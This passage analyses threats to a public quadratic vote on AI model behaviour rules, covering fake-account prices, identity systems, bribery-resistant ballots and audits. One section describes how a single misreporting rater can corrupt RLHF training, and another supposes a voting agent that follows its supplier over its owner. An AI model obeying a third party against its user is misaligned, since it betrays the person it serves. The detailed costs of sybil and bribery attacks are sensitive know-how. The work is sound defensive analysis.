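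Even an honest organiser can publish a misleading total. On Regulations.gov, the US government's website for public comments, people who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed this option in September 2026. With quadratic voting, even a correct total could mislead people, because a headline that a rule won "by 126 votes" would sound like 126 people, although 13 accounts could have cast those votes.

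Outsiders could also try to manipulate the model's training. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who lost the vote could try to influence these comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that under one existing method, a single person who misreports her preferences can, in the worst case, make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature of the responses that otherwise matters to nobody.

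They also proved that a training method that never rewards people for misreporting achieves, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of people giving feedback. These are worst-case results for a simplified model of preferences. A developer that hires its own reviewers can also check who they are, so the danger is probably smaller than in an open vote. It would be greater if the developer invited the public to do the comparisons.

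Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's preferences separately and using the median, which one extreme person can barely move. Under further assumptions, this leaves people little reason to misreport. On a quadratic ballot, the median would remove the attacker's advantage. In the ten-rule example, the median voter casts 3.16 votes in favour, and 13 fake accounts casting 10 votes each against do not change that. The attacker would again need 41 fake accounts. But the median would also defeat the purpose of quadratic voting. It is positive whenever more than half the voters are in favour, so a minority with strong feelings could never win.

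## Identity checks: how far they stop fake accounts

An identity check makes an attack on a vote unprofitable if the price of an additional accepted account, multiplied by the number the attacker needs, exceeds her expected gain. Bennett and colleagues apply the same condition to DAOs, where requiring a credential for each account stops attackers from splitting tokens across accounts only as long as the credentials cost more than control of the organisation is worth. When a treasury holds millions of dollars, they expect attackers to obtain credentials for much less.

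A vote on model behaviour rules controls no treasury, so the value of winning is hard to estimate. Broadband for America's $4.2 million campaign of fake comments gives some idea of what an industry may spend on one rule, and a government might not decide on financial grounds at all. Suppose winning is worth $100,000 to a food supplement company. The table uses the earlier ballot with ten rules.

| Honest voters | Result without the attack | Fake accounts needed | Price per account at which the attack stops paying |
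|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% to 48% | 13 | About $7,700 |
| 1,000 | 60% to 40% | 64 | About $1,560 |
| 100,000 | 52% to 48% | 1,265 | About $79 |

High turnout can therefore protect a vote as much as a strict identity check does. If a check doubles the price of a fake account but halves turnout, the attack costs the same.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

An attacker can create email addresses for free. Many websites therefore also send a code to the user's phone, but vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell one-time use of a number to receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these prices in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that in the year to July 2025 the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in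 the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Even at the lower rate and without refunds, a US account would cost about $1.24, and 13 would cost about $16.

The protection that phone checks give a worldwide vote would depend mostly on the price of the cheapest numbers it accepted. Accepting numbers only from countries where they are expensive would raise that price, but it would also exclude most of the world. A sudden order for 1,265 accounts would not strain the market, because vendors keep millions of US and UK verifications in stock. In the month before national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of only 12% for Telegram and 15%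 for WhatsApp.

### Scores and social ties

Gitcoin Passport, now called Human Passport, combines several weaker signs that an account belongs to a real person. Users connect outside credentials, such as social media profiles, a record of cryptocurrency transactions or a biometric check, and receive a score. The organiser sets the minimum score. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) acknowledges that this does not prove that each account belongs to a different person, but argues that it makes having many accounts expensive.

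Fake identities may be less expensive than they look. *Airdrops* (2023) points out that many services rely on the same few checks, so someone can build a set of fake identities once and profit from it repeatedly. SIM farms also spread their costs, since one card can serve hundreds of platforms. An attacker who already owned accounts with good scores could use them in a vote on model rules for almost nothing. But an ordinary chatbot user with no cryptocurrency and few online profiles might score too low to vote.

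Social-graph systems rely on people vouching for one another. Some start from accounts known to be honest and follow short random paths along the links between accounts. If few links lead from honest people to a cluster of fakes, the paths rarely reach it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that these methods assume honest people form a well-connected group, and that attacks at the edge of the network can defeat the methods. Genuine newcomers are also at the edge, so stricter screening would exclude many of them.

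These networks have also been small. The network of the Ğ1 currency, whose members vouch for each other, had 2,590 accounts in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). The organiser of a first public vote would have to wait for a network to grow or use another community's network, whose members may not resemble the model's users.

### Iris scans

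World ID is meant to give each person exactly one credential. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. In a statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World says the Orb turns the images into an iris code, checks that the code is new, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy.

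In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) explains how such a credential can be anonymous and unique. The phone holds a secret number, and a public register holds a scrambled version of it. For each service, the phone calculates an identifier from the secret number and the service's name. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the identifier belongs to someone in the register, without revealing who. If a person voted twice with the same credential, both ballots would carry the same identifier, and the organiser could reject one.

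A service can choose how strict its check is. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three levels: a selfie, a government ID and an Orb scan. By October 2026 people in more than 150 countries could download the app, but the highest level still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). By its own count, World has verified about 18 million people, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide.

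Several governments have restricted World's iris-scanning project. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025 because the project had used its tokens to induce people to consent. The Philippines stopped the project that October on similar grounds. A month later, Thailand ordered it to delete 1.2 million iris scans (Smalley, 2025, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). An organiser who paid people to get scanned for a vote might face the same objection.

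People have also sold their credentials. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for the credentials of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. World told The Block that someone had rewarded people for signing up and sending the ID to another person's app. It changed the sign-up process and said owners could reclaim an ID with a second scan. The possibility of losing the ID would deter a buyer who wanted to keep it for years, but an attacker needs it only until she has voted.

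In April 2026 ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency investigator, shared a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale at much lower prices, starting at $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. It is unclear from the report whether those accounts had passed an Orb scan or only a weaker check, so it is poor evidence of what an Orb credential costs.

World would also be an awkward choice for a vote on OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. Voters would have to trust a project linked to the company whose rules they were judging.

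### Government ID

The simplest way to check government ID online is to ask for a photo of the document and a selfie. *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap 'Full Identity Packs' Undermine Biometric Security* (2026), from NASCUS, an association of US credit union regulators, reports that criminals can buy both in a matching pack for the price of a takeaway meal. They can also get past live video checks with software that imitates a camera. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name check.

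A credential signed by the government is harder to forge. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet containing official identity data by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss that deadline. A Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would be ready, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

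*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a way to use these wallets without telling websites who their visitors are. A person shows the wallet to one approved issuer and receives a limited number of digital tokens. The issuer signs each token without seeing its contents, so it cannot recognise the token when the person uses it. The website learns only that a person with valid ID obtained the token.

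For a vote, the issuer would give each person one token. It would tell people apart by a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but under current specifications users can delete a pseudonym and make another, so one person could collect a new token each time. The issuer could prevent this by recognising the identity document itself, but that would require the kind of tracking Porcelli wants to avoid. The Commission has discussed a pseudonym that would enforce the one-token limit, but no wallet offers one yet.

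Buterin points out that stateless people have no passport and people with several citizenships may have several, so even perfect software for checking passports would not give everyone exactly one vote. He also warns that a hostile government could issue millions of fake identities to manipulate a vote. In a vote on model rules, a government could do this to try to make a model endorse its territorial claims.

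### Real people who rent out their accounts

An identity check can confirm that an account belongs to a unique person without showing who controls it. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 to give every person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined its records up to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, Idena required all its members to take a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles by finding the order in which each set of pictures told a story. Because the test was short and simultaneous, one person could rarely maintain more than one account, though a few unusually quick people might manage two or three. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the period.

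Idena also made it risky to buy an account. It locked up 20% of each member's earnings, and a member who withdrew them lost the account's verified status. A seller could take the buyer's money, withdraw the locked earnings and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

On Idena, organisers of hidden pools got around the tests by recruiting real people to take them. The organisers took over these people's secret keys and, at best, paid them for their time. The rewards were as low as $2 to $14 for a session of about half an hour. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three controlled about 19%. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both held its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure in reporting these figures.

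Idena's pools existed because members earned regular rewards, which a one-off vote would not offer. But if the vote's organiser accepted credentials that people also used to earn money elsewhere, an attacker could rent them from existing pools.

The next table applies the reported prices to the two close votes in the earlier example. The Idena figures are rewards per session, so they are only a rough guide to what people would charge.

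| Credential | Price each | Cost of 13 | Cost of 1,265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone number, 2024–25 | $0.26 | $3 | $329 |
| Japanese phone number, 2024–25 | $4.93 | $64 | $6,200 |
| World account of unknown level, 2026 | $0.50 | $7 | $633 |
| World ID sold in China, 2023 | $30 | $390 | $38,000 |
| Idena account, up to 2022 | $2–14 | $26–182 | $2,500–17,700 |

At these prices, all of the attacks would be profitable if the result were worth $100,000 to the attacker. She would have other expenses, such as finding sellers, and might risk prosecution. But in the smaller vote, those added costs would have to be hundreds of times the highest price in the table to deter her.

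Live tests could at least make every account require some human effort. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes timed tasks tied to each identity and shows that twice as many fake accounts would then need twice as many people. But this result depends on programs almost never solving the tasks. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in one version of reCAPTCHA, a widely used test, with no more attempts than a person needs.

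A live face scan during voting would make it harder to use a credential bought long before. World does something similar on Zoom, where it compares the Orb's photo with a new selfie and the video feed. But a seller could take the selfie herself and then let the buyer fill in the ballot.

A verified voter could also let an AI agent fill in her ballot. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of World ID and similar systems hold only if people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them. Porcelli deliberately allows people to lend tokens to their own software, and the website cannot detect whether a person or their software is using a token. In a vote, such an agent might follow its supplier's preferences instead of its owner's. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 voters used the same agent, all of them verified people who had sold nothing. If the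 agent moved each of their ballots by just three votes, it would reverse the 126-vote lead in the earlier example.

### Should extra identities cost more?

Buterin argues that identity systems should not try to enforce exactly one account per person. If everyone knows that a person has only one account, an employer or government can demand to see it. He would prefer a system in which N identities cost N² times as much as one.

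If the total cost of fake accounts rose with the square of their number, attackers could no longer use them to avoid the quadratic price of votes. An attacker whose first account cost c would pay cN² for N accounts. If each account cast 10 votes on a rule, the attacker would get V = 10N votes for cV²/100. At 26 cents for the first account, 13 accounts would cost about $44 and 1,265 would cost about $416,000. Those 1,265 accounts would cost $329 at a flat price of 26 cents each.

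Buterin thinks that accepting many kinds of ID would come close to this, because most people have a few kinds and find each additional one harder to get. That seems plausible for someone collecting IDs in her own name, but an attacker who rents them from strangers pays each person about the same. Bennett and colleagues add that an organiser cannot charge fees that rise with each extra account without knowing which accounts belong to the same person, which is the problem the fees were supposed to solve.

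Refundable deposits have a similar weakness. The organiser of a 2021 funding round, writing in *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, considered requiring a deposit for each account but noted that attackers could borrow the money and people without it could not vote. He thought registering voters before the round would be more reliable, although fewer people would sign up before seeing the projects. For a vote on model rules, early registration would force attackers to pay for accounts before they knew what was on the ballot.

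### A second chamber or a minimum number of supporters

Because no single defence is enough, Bennett and colleagues suggest combining quadratic voting with another requirement. For example, a proposal might have to pass in two chambers, one that uses quadratic voting and one that counts one vote per token. Someone who flooded the quadratic chamber with fake accounts would still have to buy enough tokens to win in the token chamber.

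On a ballot about model rules, a token chamber would give wealthy people the extra influence that equal credits are meant to prevent. A head count of the same voters would be a more suitable second chamber. Suppose a rule is losing 480 to 520. An attacker would need 13 fake accounts to pass it in the quadratic vote alone. Adding the head count would raise that to 41, roughly tripling her costs.

Requiring a rule to pass both a head count and a quadratic vote would not stop an attacker who wanted to defeat a rule that was winning by 520 to 480. She would need to win in only one chamber, and 13 accounts would still be enough to win the quadratic vote. The supplement company could block a new rule on pseudoscience as easily as before. The organiser could hold a new vote whenever the chambers disagreed, but honest votes would often produce disagreements too, because a passionate minority that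 won the quadratic vote would always lose the head count.

Bennett and colleagues also propose a quorum, under which a proposal needs both enough quadratic votes and a minimum number of verified supporters. This would help most with obscure rules. Suppose only 100 people vote on a rule, each spending all their credits on it, and it is losing by 48 to 52. Five fake accounts could pass it. If every rule needed 100 supporters, the attacker would need 52 fake accounts. But the quorum would also block a rule that real people supported by 52 to 48, and it would not stop an attacker from tipping a vote in which 480 real people already supported her side.

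Vote buyers could also meet the quorum cheaply, because each seller would need to spend only one credit to count as a supporter. The design makes more sense if anyone with a phone number can vote but only people with stronger credentials count towards the quorum. A crowd of accounts verified only by phone number then could not pass a rule on its own.

### An open vote or a randomly drawn panel

The organiser could instead choose the voters at random. If she draws 1,000 people from a register of 10 million adults, an attacker would need to control about 130,000 people on the register to get 13 seats on average. Buying accounts would not help, because the attacker could not choose whom the organiser invited.

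This protection weakens if most people decline. If only 5% accept, for example, the organiser has to invite 20,000 people to fill the panel. If everyone the attacker controls accepts, she then needs only about 6,500 people on the register. That is still far harder than finding 13 sellers in an open vote. However, an attacker who learned the panel members' names could try to bribe them, so the names should stay secret until voting ends.

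The protection comes mainly from the register. If the organiser drew 1,000 people from 100,000 who had signed up online, an attacker who added about 1,300 fake entries could expect 13 seats. The US phone numbers for those entries would cost about $340.

Survey firms, which invite members from their own lists, fall somewhere in between. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, respondents on Prolific failed the best checks for AI more often than people tested in person. On a panel of 1,000, that difference would mean about 36 extra suspicious respondents, more than the 13 needed to reverse a close result. But most of them would probably be after the payment and have no reason to vote the same way.

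A random panel can also get the answer wrong when everyone is honest. If 52% of the population support a rule, there is about a one in ten chance that a panel of 1,000 will not have a majority in favour. A panel may also leave out small groups entirely, so the quadratic vote would not count their strong feelings. If one person in 1,000 has a rare illness and cares intensely about how a model gives advice on it, there is a 37% chance that nobody with the illness will be on the panel.

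An open vote would let those patients and everyone else who uses the model take part. Many people might also find it easier to accept rules they had been free to vote on. With 100,000 honest voters, an attack would need far more accounts. But organised groups would probably still turn out at higher rates than everyone else. A worldwide panel would be hard to draw because no register covers the world's population. The organiser would have to draw separate panels in countries with usable lists.

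For a vote that would bind a developer, a panel drawn from a good register seems considerably safer than an open vote using any current credential. The public could still propose rules and debate them online before the panel voted. Fake accounts might then get a bad proposal onto the ballot, but they could not vote for it.

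## Secret ballots and audits

Identity checks and random draws cannot stop a genuine voter from selling her vote. Secret ballots discourage vote buying and vote trading, but only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. Otherwise, a buyer could demand proof before paying. Specialists use the term "receipt-free" for a system that prevents such proof.

The losing side needs evidence that the organiser counted every ballot correctly and that no ballot came from an invented person. A published list of names and ballots would provide much of it, but would also let anyone who sold their vote prove to the buyer how they voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, argues that a system can offer both secrecy and verifiability, and that researchers have often made them look incompatible by defining them too strictly. It also warns that a secure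 design does not guarantee a secure implementation.

### Why removing the names is not enough

Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, showed that a vote buyer could use even a list of only the amounts people spent. In the original version of quadratic voting, which they considered, v votes cost v² cents. A buyer finds two people who already favour her side and tells each to spend exactly $42.13, an amount nobody else is likely to choose. If the organiser publishes the list of payments, she can check it for two entries of $42.13. Each payment buys about 65 votes, so she gets 130 votes for $84.26, half what she would have paid to cast them all herself.

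On an equal-credit ballot, a buyer could identify each seller's ballot by a pattern of votes on the rules the buyer doesn't care about. On the earlier ballot with ten rules and 100 credits, a seller uses 81 credits to cast 9 votes against the target rule. On each of the other nine rules, she casts one vote for, one vote against or none, as the buyer instructs. These votes use at most 9 credits and allow 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns, so every seller can have her own. If the organiser publishes the ballots without names, the buyer can search them for the patterns. The buyer would need at most 22 sellers to reverse the 126-vote lead in the earlier example, compared with 19 if each seller put all her credits on the target rule.

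The organiser can prevent this by publishing only the total for each rule, but then outsiders need some other way to check the count.

### Park and Rivest's encrypted count

Park and Rivest first describe a toy version that uses wax. A voter who wants v votes pays v² in cash, receives a block of wax weighing v grams and drops it into one of two closed containers. Officials melt the wax, then open the containers and weigh it. Everyone can watch the weighing, but nobody can tell how much any single block weighed.

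The practical design uses encryption instead of wax. A voter shows identification at a polling place and enters her votes on a machine behind a screen. The machine prints a readable paper ballot, which she puts in a ballot box, and a receipt with an encrypted copy of her votes, which she takes home. The organiser posts the encrypted copy on a public website next to her name. She can check that it matches her receipt, but she cannot use the receipt to show a vote buyer how she voted.

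Anyone can combine the encrypted votes on the website into an encrypted total without decrypting any of them. Several trustees each hold part of the key, and at least a set number, say three out of five, must cooperate to decrypt anything. They decrypt only the total and publish a zero-knowledge proof that they did so correctly. The encryption also lets anyone square the encrypted votes before adding them, which gives the total voters should have paid.

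The voter still has to trust that the machine encrypted what she entered, but she can test it before casting her vote. If she challenges the machine, it must prove what it encrypted. The challenged ballot doesn't count, and she starts again. A rigged machine could reverse the 126-vote lead by altering the ballots of ten supporters so that all their credits went against the rule. If 5% of voters issued challenges, it would have about a 60% chance of escaping detection. In a head count, it would need to alter 21 ballots, and its chance would be 34%. A quadratic vote therefore needs more voters willing to check. If 25% issued challenges in the quadratic vote, the machine's chance would fall to about 6%.

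All this requires a polling place, but a worldwide vote on model behaviour rules would almost certainly take place online, and a vote buyer can watch someone vote at home. Park and Rivest describe an online version based on the existing Helios system, but they recommend it only for low-stakes surveys and do not support online voting in government elections. They also offer no remedy for collusion among voters who trust one another.

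Pereira and Rønne, in *End-to-End Verifiable Quadratic Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, developed an online version better suited to equal credits, in which every voter starts with the same budget and proves, without revealing her votes, that she has not overspent it. In Park and Rivest's design, encrypted votes stay on the public record, and someone may break the encryption years later. In Pereira and Rønne's version, the public data would reveal no votes even then. This protection matters for questions such as how a model should discuss politics, because a voter may later live under a government that dislikes her answer.

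Both designs publish the names of those who voted, so that outsiders can contact them and ask whether they took part. This is a good way to find invented voters, but it also lets a buyer pay supporters of a rule not to vote and then check that they didn't. In the ten-rule example, about 40 absent supporters would be enough to defeat the rule.

### MACI: votes that a voter can secretly cancel

Vitalik Buterin proposed a different approach in 2019 in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI). Under MACI, a voter can prove that she sent a particular vote, but not that it counted.

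Each voter registers a public key after an identity check and signs her votes with the matching private key. She encrypts each vote so that only one person, the coordinator, can read it, and posts it on a blockchain. She can also post an encrypted message that replaces her key, after which any vote signed with the old key is void. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of message apart. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, discards the void votes, adds up the rest and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules.

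Even if a seller shows a buyer her encrypted vote and proves what it contains, the buyer cannot tell whether she had already replaced her key, which would invalidate the vote. Nobody can see running totals either, so an attacker cannot wait until the last hour and buy exactly as many votes as needed.

MACI, developed by Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), supports quadratic ballots, and Gitcoin has used it in some of its funding rounds, according to PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026). Anyone can check the proof of the count, and even a dishonest coordinator cannot change a vote or leave one out.

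However, PSE acknowledges that the coordinator can still read every vote, tell a briber who kept their word, or refuse to publish a result. If the coordinator loses the key, nobody can count the votes. A developer that ran a MACI vote on its own model's rules could see how each account had voted and suppress a result it disliked. In its *2025 Roadmap* (2025), PSE planned to divide the coordinator's role among several parties. Another proposal, *Adding anonymization to MACI*, would let voters swap their keys for new ones that the coordinator cannot trace back to them. A dishonest coordinator could still help a briber, but would no longer know who had cast which vote.

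Other systems have similar weaknesses. PSE compared 12 private voting systems, including its own, and judged only four of them fully receipt-free. One of these, SIV, lets a voter ask the polling authority to secretly cancel her vote and accept a new one, but the authority could report this to the briber. Such systems are already used in politics. PSE describes a vote using SIV to replace a Utah state senator, in which about 70,000 people were expected to be eligible.

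The order of messages can also let voters prove how they voted. In the discussion below Buterin's proposal, one participant pointed out that the first person to post a message cannot have replaced her key earlier, so she can vote, immediately replace her key with one that nobody holds, and sell proof of her vote. Groups can do this too. Suppose 20 sellers post their votes one after another, and the buyer can read all but five of the earlier messages. At most five sellers can have replaced their keys beforehand, so the buyer knows that at least 15 of the votes were cast as agreed. Someone suggested in reply that the voting software could replace everyone's key automatically at the start.

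*MACI research problems* notes that later versions process messages in reverse order, so key changes no longer work quite as Buterin described. A voter can still cancel her earlier votes with a message near the end, so the safest time for a seller to prove her vote is probably the last moment before voting closes.

A proof of the count can also prove too little. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting* is a developer's account of a small test system. The system's proof showed that the coordinator had correctly added up some set of 100 encrypted ballots, but not that these were the ballots people had submitted. A voter with modified software could also vote more than once. MACI prevents the first problem by keeping a tamper-proof record of all messages, but an organiser who wrote a new system could easily make the same mistakes. This matters in practice because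 the same account reports that MACI's code repository has been archived since 19 August 2026, so someone would have to maintain the code before a developer could rely on it.

### Handing over keys and automating bribes

A vote seller could give the buyer her private key instead of a receipt. Buterin's design makes this unattractive for both. The seller still has a copy of the key, so either of them could replace it, and the buyer has only about a 50% chance of doing so first. Each voter also puts down a deposit, which anyone with her key can take.

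These defences fail if the seller never has the key herself. Some computer chips have a protected area that runs a program even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. If such a program creates the key and signs only the votes that a buyer has approved, the seller cannot secretly change her vote. Buterin listed this among the problems that MACI does not solve.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working bribery scheme on this kind of hardware. Their "Dark DAO" pays people if and only if they vote as instructed, so neither buyer nor seller can cheat the other, and it keeps participants' identities confidential. The program removes most of the difficulties that vote buyers face in ordinary elections, where they have to organise many sellers, leave traces and rely on people who may cheat them.

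Austgen and colleagues also proved that quadratic voting can make bribes more effective on a token-weighted ballot. Suppose 100 people hold 1 token each and one person holds 10,000. With one vote per token, bribing all 100 small holders buys about 1% of the votes. Under the square-root rule, it buys half. The briber gains only if the small holders do not raise their prices to match their greater influence. People who barely follow the vote probably would not raise them, though people who care about the result might.

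They did not regard Dark DAOs as a current threat, because today's DAOs are not very decentralised and a briber can approach the few largest token holders directly. That reasoning would not apply to a vote on model behaviour rules in which thousands of people had equal budgets.

Buterin suggested a test at registration to catch keys that the voter doesn't control. The voter splits her private key into two numbers that add up to it and seals each on paper in its own envelope. An official opens one envelope and checks the number against values she has published. Somebody whose key is locked inside a chip can fill one envelope correctly but not both, so the official catches her half the time. She would pass ten rounds about one time in a thousand. But the voter has to attend in person, which few people would do to vote on a chatbot's default behaviour.

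A buyer could also install a camera or monitoring software to watch someone vote. In the discussion of MACI, one participant argued that a system can be useful without preventing this, because surveillance is expensive and a seller could vote again on another computer. That seems right for a buyer who needs 1,000 votes, but a buyer could watch 19 sellers in person.

### QV-net: no coordinator

*QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to trust anyone else with the ballots. Voters encrypt their own ballots and prove that they stayed within their budgets. Once everyone has voted, anyone can calculate the totals from the public record, without a coordinator or trustees to decrypt them. Each voter learns only the totals and her own ballot. In tests based on real DAO votes, voting took a few milliseconds and counting took at most 255 milliseconds.

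Secrecy from other people is weaker than receipt-freeness, which means a voter can't prove to anyone how she voted. In most systems where a voter encrypts her own ballot, she can keep the random numbers her computer used and give them to a buyer, who can use them to check her vote in the public record. QV-net has no obvious defence against this, because it has no coordinator who could quietly accept a replacement vote. Counting only after all the ballots are in may also be awkward in a large vote, because in many systems of this type one registered person who never votes can hold up the result.

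QV-net looks attractive for a committee whose members distrust any central authority. MACI's weakness seems less serious than QV-net's in an open vote where companies might pay voters, provided that several independent bodies share the coordinator's key.

### Auditing a vote on model behaviour rules

None of these systems can show whether the voters were genuine, whether anyone paid them or what the developer did with the result. An audit would have to cover all three. No organiser appears to have carried out the whole procedure described here, but several parts have precedents.

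The audit begins before anyone votes, when the organiser publishes the exact text of each rule, the number of credits, the vote-counting formula and the grounds for excluding an account. She also explains how she merged similar proposals and what the developer has promised to do with the results. Election officials routinely settle such matters in advance, but Gitcoin decided how to handle suspicious donors in its ninth round only after it had found more of them than it could review.

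An independent body then checks the voter list by contacting a random sample of the people on it. Suppose 13 fake accounts have joined 1,000 honest voters. A sample of 100 would include at least one fake account 74% of the time, and a sample of about 210 would include one 95% of the time. The sample hardly has to grow with turnout. With 100,000 honest voters and the 1,265 fake accounts needed to reverse the same percentage lead, about 240 would be enough. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every fake account they check. A short video call might expose every invented person, but not real people who have rented out their accounts. Election authorities already check their registers, and Gitcoin paid people to review accounts, but calling a random sample of voters in a quadratic vote is a proposal.

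The next step is to look for clusters of similar ballots. Gitcoin did this with donations, but by its own estimates more than a third of the accounts it excluded in one round belonged to honest people. Voters who follow the same campaign group or ask the same AI model for advice would also form clusters. Auditors who find a cluster should therefore contact the voters rather than delete their votes. An attacker can avoid detection by varying the votes on rules she doesn't care about, so finding no clusters is weak evidence that there was no manipulation.

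This step conflicts with secrecy, because somebody has to read individual ballots. The designs differ in whether that is possible.

| Design | Who could read a single ballot | Could auditors look for clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Rivest, at a polling place | Enough trustees acting together, or whoever opens the box of paper ballots | Yes, from the paper ballots |
| Pereira and Rønne | Enough key holders acting together | Only if they agreed to decrypt single ballots |
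| MACI | The coordinator | Yes, with the coordinator's help |
| QV-net | Only the voter | No |

The auditors should see the ballots without names and never publish them, since a vote buyer could search them for a distinctive pattern of votes that identifies a seller's ballot. The auditors should keep the ballots until the deadline for complaints has passed. In Colorado, RadicalxChange deleted the individual score sheets after adding them up, so nobody could investigate later.

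An organiser could publish the credits spent on each rule without opening any ballots, using the encrypted squares that Park and Rivest use to check how much money voters paid. Auditors could compare these figures with the vote totals to see which results depended on a few voters who each cast many votes, although that would not prove manipulation.

### Publishing how many ballots would reverse each result

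For every rule, the auditors then publish how many fake or bought ballots could have changed the result. With 100 credits per person, a fake account can move a total by up to 10 votes. A bought ballot can move it by up to 20, if the seller would otherwise have cast 10 votes on the other side. Auditors who see only the totals have to assume this worst case.

The organiser also needs a limit below which a result is too close to trust. Suppose the auditors check a random 300 of 1,000 accounts and find no fakes. They can then be 95% confident that the whole list contains no more than eight. They have no comparable way to estimate how many voters sold their ballots, so they might allow for ten, or 1%. Eight fake accounts and ten bought ballots could together have moved a total by 280 votes (8 × 10 + 10 × 20). The table applies this limit to four results from earlier examples.

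| Voters for and against | How they spent their credits | Lead in votes | Fake accounts to reverse it | Fewest bought ballots to reverse it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–400 | Evenly on ten rules | 632 | 64 | 32 | Adopt |
| 520–480 | Everything on this rule | 400 | 41 | 21 | Adopt |
| 520–480 | Evenly on ten rules | 126 | 13 | 7 | Delay or rerun |
| 208–192 | Evenly on four rules | 80 | 9 | 5 | Delay or rerun |

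When voters spread their credits evenly over ten rules, a rule would need about 54.5% support to clear the limit, so many honest results would fall short. The limit also helps an attacker who only wants to block a rule. To defeat the rule with a 632-vote lead, she would have to bribe 49 of its supporters to spend all their credits against it, but bribing 27 would be enough to bring the lead below 280 votes and delay the rule.

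A delay is therefore a poor final outcome. The organiser should rerun close votes, preferably with a randomly drawn panel. If the rerun is also close, the developer could keep the existing rule and say openly that the public is divided.

Many places recount close elections automatically, and courts sometimes order new elections. Publishing a reversal figure for each item in a quadratic vote appears to be new. The nearest precedent is Gitcoin's "fraud tax", which measured how much money suspicious accounts had moved between projects.

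### From the result to the model's behaviour

The last part of the audit compares each rule that voters approved with the rule the developer adopted for the model. The developer publishes both versions side by side and explains every difference. For example, if voters approved "Say plainly when a claim is pseudoscience" and the final rule adds "unless the user has asked for a sympathetic account", readers can judge how much of the rule the exception leaves intact.

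The auditors also need to test the model, which would extend Shiller and Lee's idea of attaching a test prompt to each rule. Before the vote, the auditors could write 200 questions about health claims, publish 20 as examples and keep the rest sealed so that the developer could not train the model on them. After training, they would put the sealed questions to the old and new models. If the share of plain answers rose from 60% to 62%, chance could easily explain the difference, but a rise to 85% would be convincing. Some questions should concern unusual but respectable science, to check that the model had not started dismissing everything unfamiliar as pseudoscience. The auditors would have to repeat the tests with new questions for each major version of the model.

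Developers have done parts of this. Anthropic tested the model it had trained on the public's principles, and OpenAI reported what it did with the proposals from its 2025 exercise. An independent record that runs from a binding public vote to a released model's behaviour is still a proposal.

### Secrecy for citizens, openness for representatives

The Colorado judge required openness because legislators answer to their constituents. Members of the public who vote on model behaviour rules represent only themselves, so their ballots can stay secret.

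PSE recommends a similar division for DAOs. Voters would keep their ballots and their choice of delegate secret, but delegates would vote openly. Otherwise, a delegate could publicly support one option and secretly vote for another. Delegates' open ballots also help people who lack the time to study every proposal. Someone unsure about a rule on medical advice could check how a patients' association had voted, then vote the same way or the opposite way.

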